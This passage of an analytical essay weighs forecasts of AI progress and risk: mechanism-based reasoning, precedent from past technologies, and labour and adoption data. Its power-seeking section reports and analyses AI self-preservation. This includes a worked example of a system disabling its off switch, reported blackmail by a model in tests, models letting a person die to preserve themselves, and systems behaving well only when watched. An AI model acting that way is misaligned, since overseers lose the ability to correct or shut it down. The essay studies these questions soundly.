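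Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The project later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. When GPT-5 came out, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) had already pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a well-known programming test by the end of August, and the best model had 75%. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, while one of the scenario's curves reached four-hour tasks by the end of the year.

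By November 2026 Mowshowitz was arguing that the speed-up at Anthropic had put progress several months ahead of the scenario. He also noted that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the same month, Naam looked at real research tasks inside companies such as OpenAI and found the scenario far too fast. They can both be right, because research at one company can accelerate while its agents still fail at much of the work people give them.

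Most of the tournament's participants predicted slower progress on the benchmarks than occurred, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress. *AI 2027* had the smaller error, but it was forecasting less than a year ahead, and the participants were forecasting three years ahead. Extending a recent trend would have beaten most of the participants, as it often beats people who think that a steep curve must soon flatten.

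Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have not necessarily underestimated the danger. An estimate of the danger combines the chance that people build very powerful AI by some date with the chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of such AI by 2040 and a 5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a total of 0.5%. If the forecaster raises the chance of such AI by 2040 to 60% because of benchmark results, the total rises to 3%. For 2100, the same forecaster may already have put the chance of such AI at 90%, so expecting it earlier could hardly change the total. In both cases the 5% stays the same, unless faster progress leaves people less time to prepare, because results in a mathematics contest are almost no evidence about whether very powerful AI would cause a catastrophe.

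The institute found no clear relation between its participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. A set of 38 questions, only some of them about AI, was unlikely to settle whether such a relation exists. The AI questions were also closely related, since the same improvements in language models raised the scores on several tests at once. A forecaster who did well on all four benchmark questions may have been right only about how much language models would improve.

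## Reasoning from mechanisms where there is no precedent

Before July 1945 nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon, so there was no base rate or trend to rely on. Some physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American bombs, worried that an explosion might start a chain of nuclear reactions that would burn up the atmosphere. They had to use what they knew about nuclei and heat to work out whether this could happen.

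They were reasoning from a mechanism, the causal process that produces an outcome. We identify the process, ask which of its parts will stay the same in the new conditions, and derive the result. We can predict a pendulum's period when released from 170 degrees in the same way, even if nobody has yet released it from that angle.

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. The gain would come mostly from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. The region loses energy mainly through radiation, which hot electrons emit as they pass nuclei and which escapes because air is transparent to it. The same physical laws govern both processes in a fireball and in a laboratory. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they assumed the worst case, in which the nuclei react whenever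 they touch and every reaction releases as much energy as the most dangerous one.

Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Three of the scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test, as report LA-602. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could produce temperatures that high. Even then, the electrons would lose further energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

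*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the danger "fairly definitively refuted" by this analysis. It also discusses a well-known story from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported the physicist Arthur Compton as saying that he would have called off the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculation gave slightly less. It is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have given that figure. LA-602 compares gains with losses and contains no frequency from which to derive a probability.

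### When the argument leaves something out

On 1 March 1954 the same laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. The designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, and that reaction produced most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

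Castle Bravo's designers knew at least as much nuclear physics as LA-602 drew on, but their task was harder. To predict the bomb's yield, they needed a complete list of the reactions that mattered. LA-602 only had to show that the energy gains could not exceed a certain amount. An overlooked reaction between nitrogen nuclei would have made little difference, because the calculation already assumed that every collision was as bad as possible. Reasoning from a mechanism is most reliable in new conditions when we can put a limit on how much the parts we don't understand could matter.

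Ord and colleagues call Castle Bravo a failure of the model, meaning the description of that particular case. The background theory can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. People also make mistakes in calculation. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

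A probability calculated from a mechanism is therefore only the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Let $X$ stand for the catastrophe and $A$ for "the argument is sound". The total probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious error, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

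$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for that chance. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

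Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. One safety analysis for a particle collider used about 30 steps to put the risk of a disaster at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to estimate.

The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 95% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should believe $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5$, or 50%. The 5% has to come from outside the argument, and a base rate from past technologies is one possible source. So even people who trust their account of the mechanism more than any precedent need an estimate of the risk if that account is wrong.

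A second argument helps if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Physicists assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes argued that such holes would evaporate at once. They added arguments based on electric charge and the survival of very dense stars, in case the holes did not evaporate. Arguments about AI are often less independent. For example, ten different stories of an AI takeover may all assume that AI systems will form long-term goals, and all ten fail if that assumption is false.

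### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists at Los Alamos could rely on the laws of physics to hold in the fireball, but in biology and the social sciences it is often unclear whether a mechanism will work the same way elsewhere. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the philosopher Daniel Steel's treatment of this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed the poison to people, and they wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans.

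We can apply the results of a rat test to humans only if the rat's body deals with the poison much as ours does. But to show that, it seems we would already have to know what the poison does in humans, and then we would not need the test. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

Steel's solution is to compare only some stages of the process. Researchers trace the whole mechanism in the animal, then look in humans at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. They can often focus on the later stages, since an earlier difference matters only if it changes what comes later. In the first stage of digestion, rats, mice and humans all converted aflatoxin in much the same way. In the next, mice made the product harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Aflatoxin also caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. Steel concluded that the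 rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle, because the comparison relied on human studies that made the rats redundant. But those laboratory studies did not follow anyone from exposure to cancer, and the evidence for that part of the chain came from the rats.

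Their other objection, which is more troubling for Steel, is that researchers can compare the stages they know about and miss a different route to the outcome. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because extra heartbeats seemed to lead to sudden death. In a trial, 4.5% of patients taking one of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat within about ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. The drugs had activated a mechanism that nobody suspected. Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms help when the evidence for them is strong. Aspirin, for example, helps after a stroke caused by a blocked artery but can harm after one caused by a burst artery, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had.

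Aflatoxin was also an easier case than superintelligence because people had already eaten it and some of them had developed liver cancer, so the question was whether aflatoxin had caused the cancer. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes this kind of question from predicting what will happen in a population where nobody has yet observed either the cause or the effect. Suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one region, and we want to know whether they would do so in another where nobody has ever handed any out. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and statistics from the new region cannot show whether people there would do that or use the nets for fishing, as people have in some places.

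We could still test whether the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes, and ask people what they would do with a net. Researchers can likewise study parts of the process in existing AI systems. People may misreport their intentions, as Khosrowi notes, but asking AI systems about theirs is even less helpful, because training has rewarded the systems for giving particular answers. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about AI systems that describe themselves as friendly.

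The thing whose effects we want to predict can also change the mechanism we are reasoning from. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone gained. But landowners had to harvest quickly between crops, so they began renting machines and hired fewer of their poorer neighbours. They also had less reason to offer the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure labour. An economist who understood the village perfectly before the project could still have been wrong about its effects, and someone who understands perfectly how societies have managed technology so far could be wrong about the effects of advanced AI.

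### Would capable AI systems seek power?

The best-known mechanism argument about AI comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any purpose.

1. Some advanced AI systems will pursue goals over long periods, choosing actions for their likely effects.
2. For most goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it has more money, computing power and influence, and if nobody switches it off.
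3. A capable enough system will recognise this.
4. Therefore such a system will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown, unless something else in its goals or its situation outweighs the advantage.

A system could have reason to disable its off switch without hating people or fearing death. Suppose it cares only about finishing a job, which it is sure to do unless people switch it off first, and there is a 20% chance that they will. Disabling the switch raises its chance of finishing from 80% to 100%. Now suppose developers have also given it an aversion to resisting people, which subtracts 0.3 on a scale where finishing the job is worth 1. Disabling the switch then has an expected value of 0.7, and leaving it alone has an expected value of 0.8, so the system leaves it alone. But if the chance of shutdown rises to 40%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.6, and the system will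 disable it. Its developers could have tested it many times at 20% without seeing it do so.

The premise about most goals is nearly a truism for a single system with a clear goal, and it remains true as systems become more capable, which is the argument's main strength outside the range of past cases. It is less certain that the premise holds for "most" goals. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a system choose among nine others. If its goals rank all ten at random, its favourite outcome requires staying on 90% of the time. But developers do not choose goals at random, and the figure depends on how we divide up the outcomes, as with the principle of indifference. Gaining resources also has drawbacks, and a system that people could easily stop may do better by cooperating with them than by trying to gain influence.

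Critics have doubted that AI systems will have goals of the required kind. *But AI is Different* points out that humans and chimpanzees are not strict optimisers, and suggests that strict optimisation may not be coherent for a mind with little data. But the argument needs much less than strict optimisation. Most people want more money, even though they are inconsistent and easily distracted. A better objection is that a system might do each task it is given and have no further goals, so it would have little use for resources beyond the task. This would protect us less if the tasks were long, and companies have good commercial reasons to give AI systems longer ones.

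Some evidence suggests that existing systems can recognise the value of staying in operation. Yudkowsky and Soares cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and an invented scenario in which several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize, replies that such behaviour is rare and is human rather than alien. The rarity matters, but the resemblance to humans is little comfort, since humans often seek power too. The tests may also be weaker evidence for the mechanism than they seem, because a model that has read thousands of stories about machines that refuse to die might act out such a story without having worked out that survival serves its goals. Either kind of model would be dangerous, but we would have reason to expect the same behaviour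 from systems trained on different stories only if the model had worked this out.

Following Steel, we would compare present and future systems at the points where they are most likely to differ. Two such points are whether a system's goals outlast its task and whether its restraint holds when it has more to gain by resisting. Researchers can vary both in experiments, but only within the range of systems they have.

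### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

In a debate with Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky called his way of reasoning the "weak inside view". He accepted that detailed forecasts made from the inside tend to fail, but he thought that the outside view fails too once the underlying causes have changed enough. In that situation he would look for the largest changes in the causes and describe their consequences roughly, without dates or amounts. One of his examples was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If its pace depends on how fast human engineers think, we shouldn't expect the same pace after much faster minds take over the engineering.

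Hanson objected that it is very easy to invent new abstractions, and that we should test them on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Economists had tested their concepts of growth on a great deal of data, but nobody had done the same for Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation as a general force behind evolution, human design and AI. When a LessWrong user later asked for evidence that the weak inside view did better than chance, Hanson was also sceptical, but said he would defer to systematic data. He suggested collecting past topics, recording what each style of analysis implied at the time, and checking which had been right.

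That would be a fair test, and Hanson's objection is a good reason to distrust a forecast that depends on a new concept. The objection is weaker against the argument about resources, because economists, historians and biologists have plenty of experience with firms, states and animals that compete for resources they can put to many uses. But nobody has tested on familiar cases whether AI training produces systems enough like firms and animals for this experience to apply.

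We can also learn less from the weak inside view than its conclusions sometimes suggest. The Moore's law example is a reason to think the old trend may break, but not that progress would become a thousand times faster. Chip makers also have to build factories and run experiments, and faster thought would speed those up by an unknown amount. Any specific figure needs a separate argument.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

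*But AI is Different* (May 2026) argues that this kind of reasoning is self-sealing. It starts with three reassuring arguments: that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, that no known mind is a strict optimiser, and that a shortage of computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself. It argues that the usual replies to these rely on three moves.

- "Reference-class escape" puts the future system outside every sample of past cases.
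- Treating capability as a "universal solvent" makes every obstacle disappear, since a cleverer system could always find a way round it.
- "Disanalogy on demand" leaves the system so vague that it can differ from any precedent in whatever respect the argument needs.

The complaint about the universal solvent is the most damaging, because "it would find a way" does not describe a mechanism. The physicists at Los Alamos had to say how much energy the air would gain and from which reactions. Someone who thinks AI could get around a shortage of chips can similarly name a route, such as algorithms that need less computing, and we can then look at how fast algorithms have been improving. If they can't name a route, the shortage should count against their forecast. The other two complaints are much weaker once someone has said in advance which difference matters and why.

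*But AI is Different* also claims there is a "predict–postdict gap". Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output. The paper argues that if we can't explain what has already happened, we should be even worse at predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone. But dividing the credit for an event among many causes can be harder than predicting it. Doctors can be confident that heavy smokers will get more lung cancer than non-smokers without being able to say whether smoking caused a particular patient's tumour. If the gap is real, it is as much of a problem for the argument from precedent, which depends on knowing why people managed to control earlier technologies.

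The AI agent that commented on the essay also concluded that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when one possible error is far worse than the other. That may be good advice, but it does not answer the charge, because a danger that no evidence could make less credible would then justify caution forever.

Barnett and his co-authors make a similar accusation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and people rarely catch them plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour says little about a system's real motives, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and his co-authors reply that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might also have poisoned them, but we should not believe this without specific evidence of a plot. They add that Yudkowsky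 did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave well, and later maintained that his theory had always been compatible with them.

The comparison with the colleague leaves out how much we know about people. We have met thousands of colleagues and hardly any were poisoners, which is why the plot is so improbable. We have no such record for systems more capable than we are. A point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, also notes that AI systems may not try to escape or take over unless they know they could. In that case we would see few plots among today's systems whether or not the theory of danger is true. Suppose that theory gives a 90% chance that present systems would mostly behave well, and the theory of safety gives 99%. Someone who gave the two theories equal odds should then move only to about 52% in favour of safety after seeing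 the systems behave well.

This reply also limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can infer from bad behaviour. If good behaviour by today's systems is hardly evidence of safety because both theories predict it, bad behaviour can still be evidence of danger, but only to the extent that its absence would have been evidence of safety. If they treat blackmail in a test as strong support for their theory, they can't treat a long run of tests without blackmail as irrelevant.

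Another answer is that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. People who warned about AI made risky predictions against opponents who thought that general AI was impossible in our lifetimes or would remain a passive tool. Some people also expect capable, goal-directed AI but think developers will keep it under control, and neither side has made many predictions that would distinguish the two views. A claim can also be true even if we have no practical way to check it, but then we have good reason not to be 95% confident in it.

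### What would count against each side

Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive test comes only once, when a system first becomes able to defeat everyone. Before that, people can survive failures but may not learn much from them, and afterwards it is too late to learn. Barnett and his co-authors answer that a long range separates helpless systems from unbeatable ones. They place Microsoft in that range because nobody could easily switch the company off, but it could not conquer the world either. If AI systems pass through the range slowly enough, the two sides should expect different things to happen along the way.

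The argument about resources would look much weaker if, over several generations, developers gave more capable systems longer tasks and real chances to gain influence or avoid shutdown, and the systems took those chances less and less often. This would be evidence only if the systems understood that they had these chances and saw no sign that anyone was watching. The evidence would be stronger if the good behaviour continued when the systems had more to gain from resisting, as when the chance of shutdown rose from 20% to 40% in the example above.

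People who trust the precedent of earlier technologies should change their minds if repairs that worked on one generation of systems kept failing on the next, or if people took longer to discover and contain each incident as the systems improved. It would be worse still if systems behaved well mainly when they could tell they were being tested. That would suggest that finding a fault no longer led to fixing it as it once did. The incidents with AI agents in 2026 are early evidence on some of these points.

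The hardest result to interpret would be a clean record from systems that can hide their aims, because both sides could cite it as support. Researchers can make such a record more informative by testing how well they can detect hidden aims. One team trains a system to conceal a particular aim, and another team that doesn't know the aim tries to discover it. If the second team usually succeeds, its failure to find anything in an ordinary system is evidence that the system is hiding little, at least for systems no better at hiding things than the ones the team practised on.

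## The dispute over AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the fullest recent version of the argument from precedent. They count electricity as a normal technology too, and expect AI to change most jobs, but they think the changes will take decades and that people can keep control of AI throughout.

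1. A new AI method changes the economy only after developers build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them.
2. With earlier general-purpose technologies, these later steps took decades.
3. They took so long because of limits outside the technology, such as how fast organisations can change and how carefully people must test dangerous uses.
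4. The same limits will hold for AI, however fast the methods improve.
5. Therefore AI will transform the economy over decades.

The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners at first replaced the big steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, which saved them very little. The gains came once they gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory in the order of the work, which required new buildings, training and ways of managing people.

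Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which mostly happens after somebody suspects the infection. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, although they learn in a similar loop to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars took longer because letting them practise widely before they could drive well would have been dangerous.

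The fourth premise is true only if people continue to decide when to adopt a system and how far to trust it, AI continues to need slow trials in the real world, and better AI systems cannot remove these obstacles themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this. They expect established patterns of adoption to apply to AI "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", and they decline to predict anything beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people still direct it. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile. This limit is sensible, but it leaves out most of the future that worries their critics.

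### Who sets the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that they looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, hire technicians and train its staff, but a doctor can simply open a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because these systems are general and take instructions in ordinary language, people can use them much as they would an assistant, sometimes against their employer's rules.

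Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how long people use a system and what they use it for. Many of the doctors who use AI have it transcribe their notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

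This part of the disagreement is about facts, and better surveys could settle most of it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's example of reasoning models supports their argument less than they suggest. They report that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. One product release removed a barrier that had lasted a year, so low use doesn't always mean that habits or institutions are slow to change.

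The two sides also disagree about what to measure. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor guide to importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. Hours seem to be the right measure for productivity and wages but not for power or danger.

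Both sides accept that electrification took forty years, but they disagree about whether the causes of that delay still apply. AI laboratories are the hardest case for the view that AI is a normal technology, because they can adopt AI without rebuilding factories, face few regulators, and have staff who already know how to use the systems. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years of 2025. It expects the resulting systems to help overcome the other limits, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

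Narayanan and Kapoor think the important limits would remain. In a keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gave the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. He is right that better algorithms can't make patients age faster, but this limits how soon each result arrives, not how many results arrive. Suppose a medicine takes two years to design and ten to test. If AI made the design instant, the next medicine would arrive only two years earlier. If AI also produced fifty times as many good candidates, and someone paid for the trials, fifty times as many medicines would arrive after the ten years of testing.

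The AI Futures Project also denies that driving naturally takes two decades to learn, since teenagers learn in a few months. It attributes the difference to how much a learner gets out of each example, which could improve in AI systems. A commenter who has taught people to ride motorcycles doubted this explanation, because learners steer correctly in ways that nobody has shown them and that they find hard to believe afterwards. Perhaps they arrive with most of the skill already. If so, AI developers would need to supply that background somehow, and driving examples alone might not be enough. Either way, the two decades reflect how those particular systems learned, and later ones may not need as long.

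Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement seems to have shifted a little. In 2025 they presented their framework as valid even if AI improved its own capabilities, and conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said at the outset that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, such as through self-improvement. His critics predict such a discontinuity. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He argued that AI is much better at tasks whose results a program can check, and that creativity is very hard to check.

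### Adoption, revenue and research in 2026

Both sides wrote their main essays with figures from 2025 or earlier. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users about two months after its release, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. This growth is extremely fast by the standards of earlier technologies, though OpenAI could rely on networks and computers that were already in place.

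Businesses have moved more slowly. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show the share of American firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same Census Bureau question. We can get a rough idea of what this pace implies by assuming that AI will spread along the S-shaped curve that many technologies have followed. If $p$ is the share of firms using it, the odds

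$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

then grow by a constant factor. Here they went from 0.22 to 0.28, which is a factor of about 1.28 in eight months. At that rate half of all firms would use AI in a little over three years, and 90% in about nine.

Two points can't establish a curve, and a firm may count as a user even if it uses AI very little. Electric motors took about two decades from 1900 to go from less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories to roughly half. That was a stricter measure, because a factory with one electric motor did not count as electrified. The share of firms using AI therefore fits the normal view fairly well. So do their profits, since factories also began buying electrical equipment before they saw much gain from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier,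 but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The evidence from revenue is mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it was above $40 billion, according to The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, and Anthropic's was above $65 billion, according to the single unnamed source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). If both August figures are right, the two companies' combined worldwide revenue equals about a third of one percent of American GDP. That is still the size of an ordinary large industry, but the growth is unusual. Five more doublings would bring the total to about a tenth of American GDP, and OpenAI's latest doubling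 took roughly a year or less.

The share of AI research done by AI fits the AI Futures view best. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor described two such case studies in August in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. These findings are compatible if Claude leads a great deal of routine work. They suggest that the old limits on adoption do not apply inside the laboratories, but that AI's poor judgement still limits the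 research it can do.

That limit may also explain what Narayanan's team found when they measured reliability separately from ability. They tested whether agents give the same result each time, cope with small changes in their surroundings, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can undo. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks is useful if they are always the same 70%, because a company can assign it only those tasks. But someone has to check all its work if any task may fail without warning.

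*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction has done badly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. The objection is fair, and nobody has shown that AI can talk people into ruining themselves. But it is now hard to argue that trained people are close to the limit of what persuasion can do.

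### Jobs and the history of the horse

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep finding work. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual. As machines took over the lifting and pulling, people moved into operating them and into work that nobody had imagined. The two think more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, and Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator.

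Horses, by contrast, eventually lost most of their work to machines. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways spread during this period and created more work for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. Then cars and tractors arrived, and by 1960 only about three million were left. The historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that horses could always have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed.

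The difference is that people still had tasks at which they were worth employing, and most horses did not. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose that AI takes over a fraction $a$ of the work in some occupation, leaving the rest to people, and that demand for what the occupation produces is multiplied by $g$. Employment is then

$$L = L_0 \times g \times (1-a),$$

where $L_0$ is the number of people employed before. To keep everyone in work, demand has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-a)$.

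| Share of the work that AI takes over | Growth in demand that keeps everyone employed |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times |
| One half | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| All of it | No amount is enough |

Software is still near the top of this table. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. Engineers also have to find out what customers want and understand a program well enough to take responsibility for it. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This is close to the 27% increase we would expect if a third of the work went 2.8 times as fast and the rest was unchanged.

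The study also found that downloads did not rise correspondingly, which is less favorable to the optimists. Narayanan's argument depends on demand growing as software gets cheaper, as it has in the past. He estimates that employment in software engineering grew by a factor of roughly 10,000 while each new generation of tools made programmers nearly ten times as productive. If people don't want the extra programs, the same productivity gain means fewer programmers.

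Near the bottom of the table, the result depends heavily on whether people keep the last one percent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) uses chess to warn that they might not. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for many years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but around 2013 the person stopped adding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few other kinds of work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* offers protein shape prediction as a counterexample. Methods designed by people had levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

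"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that much of the remaining work will consist of controlling AI. But the methods of control it recommends include AI systems that judge the actions of other AI systems. If those work well, people will lose some of the checking too. Even the tasks people keep will pay little if AI can do them cheaply. Suppose a person can write four letters an hour and an AI system costs two dollars a letter. No employer would then pay the person more than eight dollars an hour, and if computing became ten times cheaper, the limit would fall to 80 cents an hour.

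Some work may be safe because customers want a person to do it. Chess players still earn money because audiences prefer to watch people play. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects spending to shift towards goods and services of this kind. The essay argues that this is unlikely to be enough, especially in poor countries, and notes that people once paid to hear bards but now mostly watch television.

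Employment figures for 2026 mostly favour the normal view so far. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that American unemployment was still below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, and that radiologists' employment and wages were rising. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted about a decade earlier that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

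Young workers are the main exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This can happen without raising unemployment much, because a firm with less work for beginners can stop hiring them and keep its experienced staff. Narayanan reports that his team looked into layoffs of software engineers that companies blamed on AI and found that every company was under financial pressure. That is a good reason to distrust companies' explanations for layoffs, but it doesn't explain why young workers in particular fared worse.

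Some of the reassuring cases are weaker than they seem. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in 2026 Narayanan described their employment as more or less stable. Both could be true if agencies still use the same translators but pay them for less work. Cash machines are another common example. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. But the number of tellers in the United States has fallen considerably since about 2010, as customers switched to banking on their phones.

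Employment data can show that AI has not yet taken over most of what people do, but to judge whether it will, we have to look at which tasks it still can't do. The number of horses grew for sixty years alongside steam power, so someone counting them in 1900 could have wrongly concluded that horses and engines would always need each other.

### Resilience or restriction

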